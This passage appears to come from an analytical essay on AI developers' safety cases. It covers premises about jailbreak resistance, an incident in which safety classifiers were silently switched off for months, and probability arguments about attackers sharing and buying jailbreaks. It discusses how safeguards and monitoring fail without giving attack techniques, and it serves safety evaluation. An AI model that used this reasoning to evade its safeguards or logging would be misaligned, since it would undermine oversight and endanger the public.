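Developers increasingly have to combine such evidence into a formal argument. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that it reviews a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. Anthropic assesses its safeguards in periodic Risk Reports.

A simplified safety argument for a heavily guarded model might have these premises:

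| | Premise | Does search support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Causing a catastrophe would require many successful exchanges with the model. | No. The evidence comes from experts and capability tests. |
| 2 | Everyone who uses the model has to go through the safeguards that the developer tested. | No. The developer has to check every route to the model. |
| 3 | The attackers of concern are very unlikely to obtain a jailbreak good enough for the task. | Partly. Search shows how hard one is to find, but not how hard it is to buy. |
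| 4 | If they do obtain one, the developer will notice and block it before they finish. | Partly. Attacks from a search can test repairs, but they can't show how long a secret jailbreak would go unnoticed. |
| 5 | Permitted answers and help from other models don't add up to a catastrophe. | No, unless the search lets the attacker combine them. |

The developer concludes from these premises that the model adds an acceptably small risk. Search best supports premise 3, but only if the automated attacker is at least as capable as the people the developer worries about.

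The argument can also fail at premise 2. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes eleven months when the company's biology classifiers didn't run on its contractor platforms, which made that premise false. According to The Next Web, an internal flag had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

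Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine those transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. This was right, and no amount of searching for jailbreaks would have justified the original rating.

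The example is also relevant to how developers should spend their effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that a search has missed a jailbreak that matters and a 10% chance that some route avoids the safeguards altogether. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 10.9%. Halving the first risk with a much larger search lowers this to about 10.5%, while halving the second by checking more of the routes lowers it to about 6%.

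The conclusion also depends on the developer's standards. In its August report, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It said its models may significantly help relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. A model could therefore have met the threshold in February and fallen below it in August, even if the same jailbreaks still worked on it.

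### Whether a higher price is enough

People who want AI developers to concentrate on making jailbreaks harder argue that attackers choose among the options they have. Banks accept some fraud and still prevent most of it, and a safeguard that stops nine attackers in ten is very valuable. The evidence on real attackers gives this view some support. Distillers harvest far less than before, and the chikungunya platform's developer sent sensitive requests elsewhere instead of trying to get past the classifiers. Failed attempts also leave evidence, so making attackers try more often gives AI developers more chances to catch them.

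The opposing argument is that attackers have to pay to find a jailbreak only once, and they can split the cost. If 100 people share a $14,000 bill, each pays $140. The attackers with the worst intentions may also care least about price, particularly if they work for a state. And if the harm is a pandemic, fixing the jailbreak afterwards won't undo it. On this view, a developer that knows a universal jailbreak probably exists can claim only to have delayed a disaster.

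Both arguments depend heavily on whether attackers share jailbreaks. Suppose 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. On average, one person has a working jailbreak if they all keep their discoveries secret, and about 13 do if anyone who finds one gives it to the others. Sharing also makes the developer more likely to discover the jailbreak, so a seller who wants it to last has to limit the number of customers.

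The case for making jailbreaks harder is stronger for cybercrime, where most attacks do limited damage and total harm depends largely on how many people attack and how often. Stopping nine attacks in ten would prevent roughly nine tenths of the damage if attackers couldn't switch to another model. They can switch, so the benefit is smaller, though it is greatest for advanced abilities that other models lack. Delaying attackers also gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. The exceptions are the disasters that OpenAI plans for, such as a self-spreading attack, where a single success could be enough to cause one.

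In biology, one successful attack could cause more harm than stopping thousands of others would prevent. Suppose only one of the 20 people has the laboratory skills to make a weapon. That person's chance of having a jailbreak is 5% if everyone works alone and 64% if they share the jailbreaks they find. A few months' delay also helps less than it does in cybersecurity, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than updating a browser.

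But to make a biological weapon, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and probably weeks of the model's help. So one surviving jailbreak is enough only for the few people who already have nearly everything else. They are also the people most likely to pass as legitimate researchers, and Anthropic concedes that a classifier can't reliably infer a researcher's intentions from highly technical questions. The company therefore considers programmes for trusted users the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. That would mean withholding such help from everyone else, including customers whose requests look harmless.
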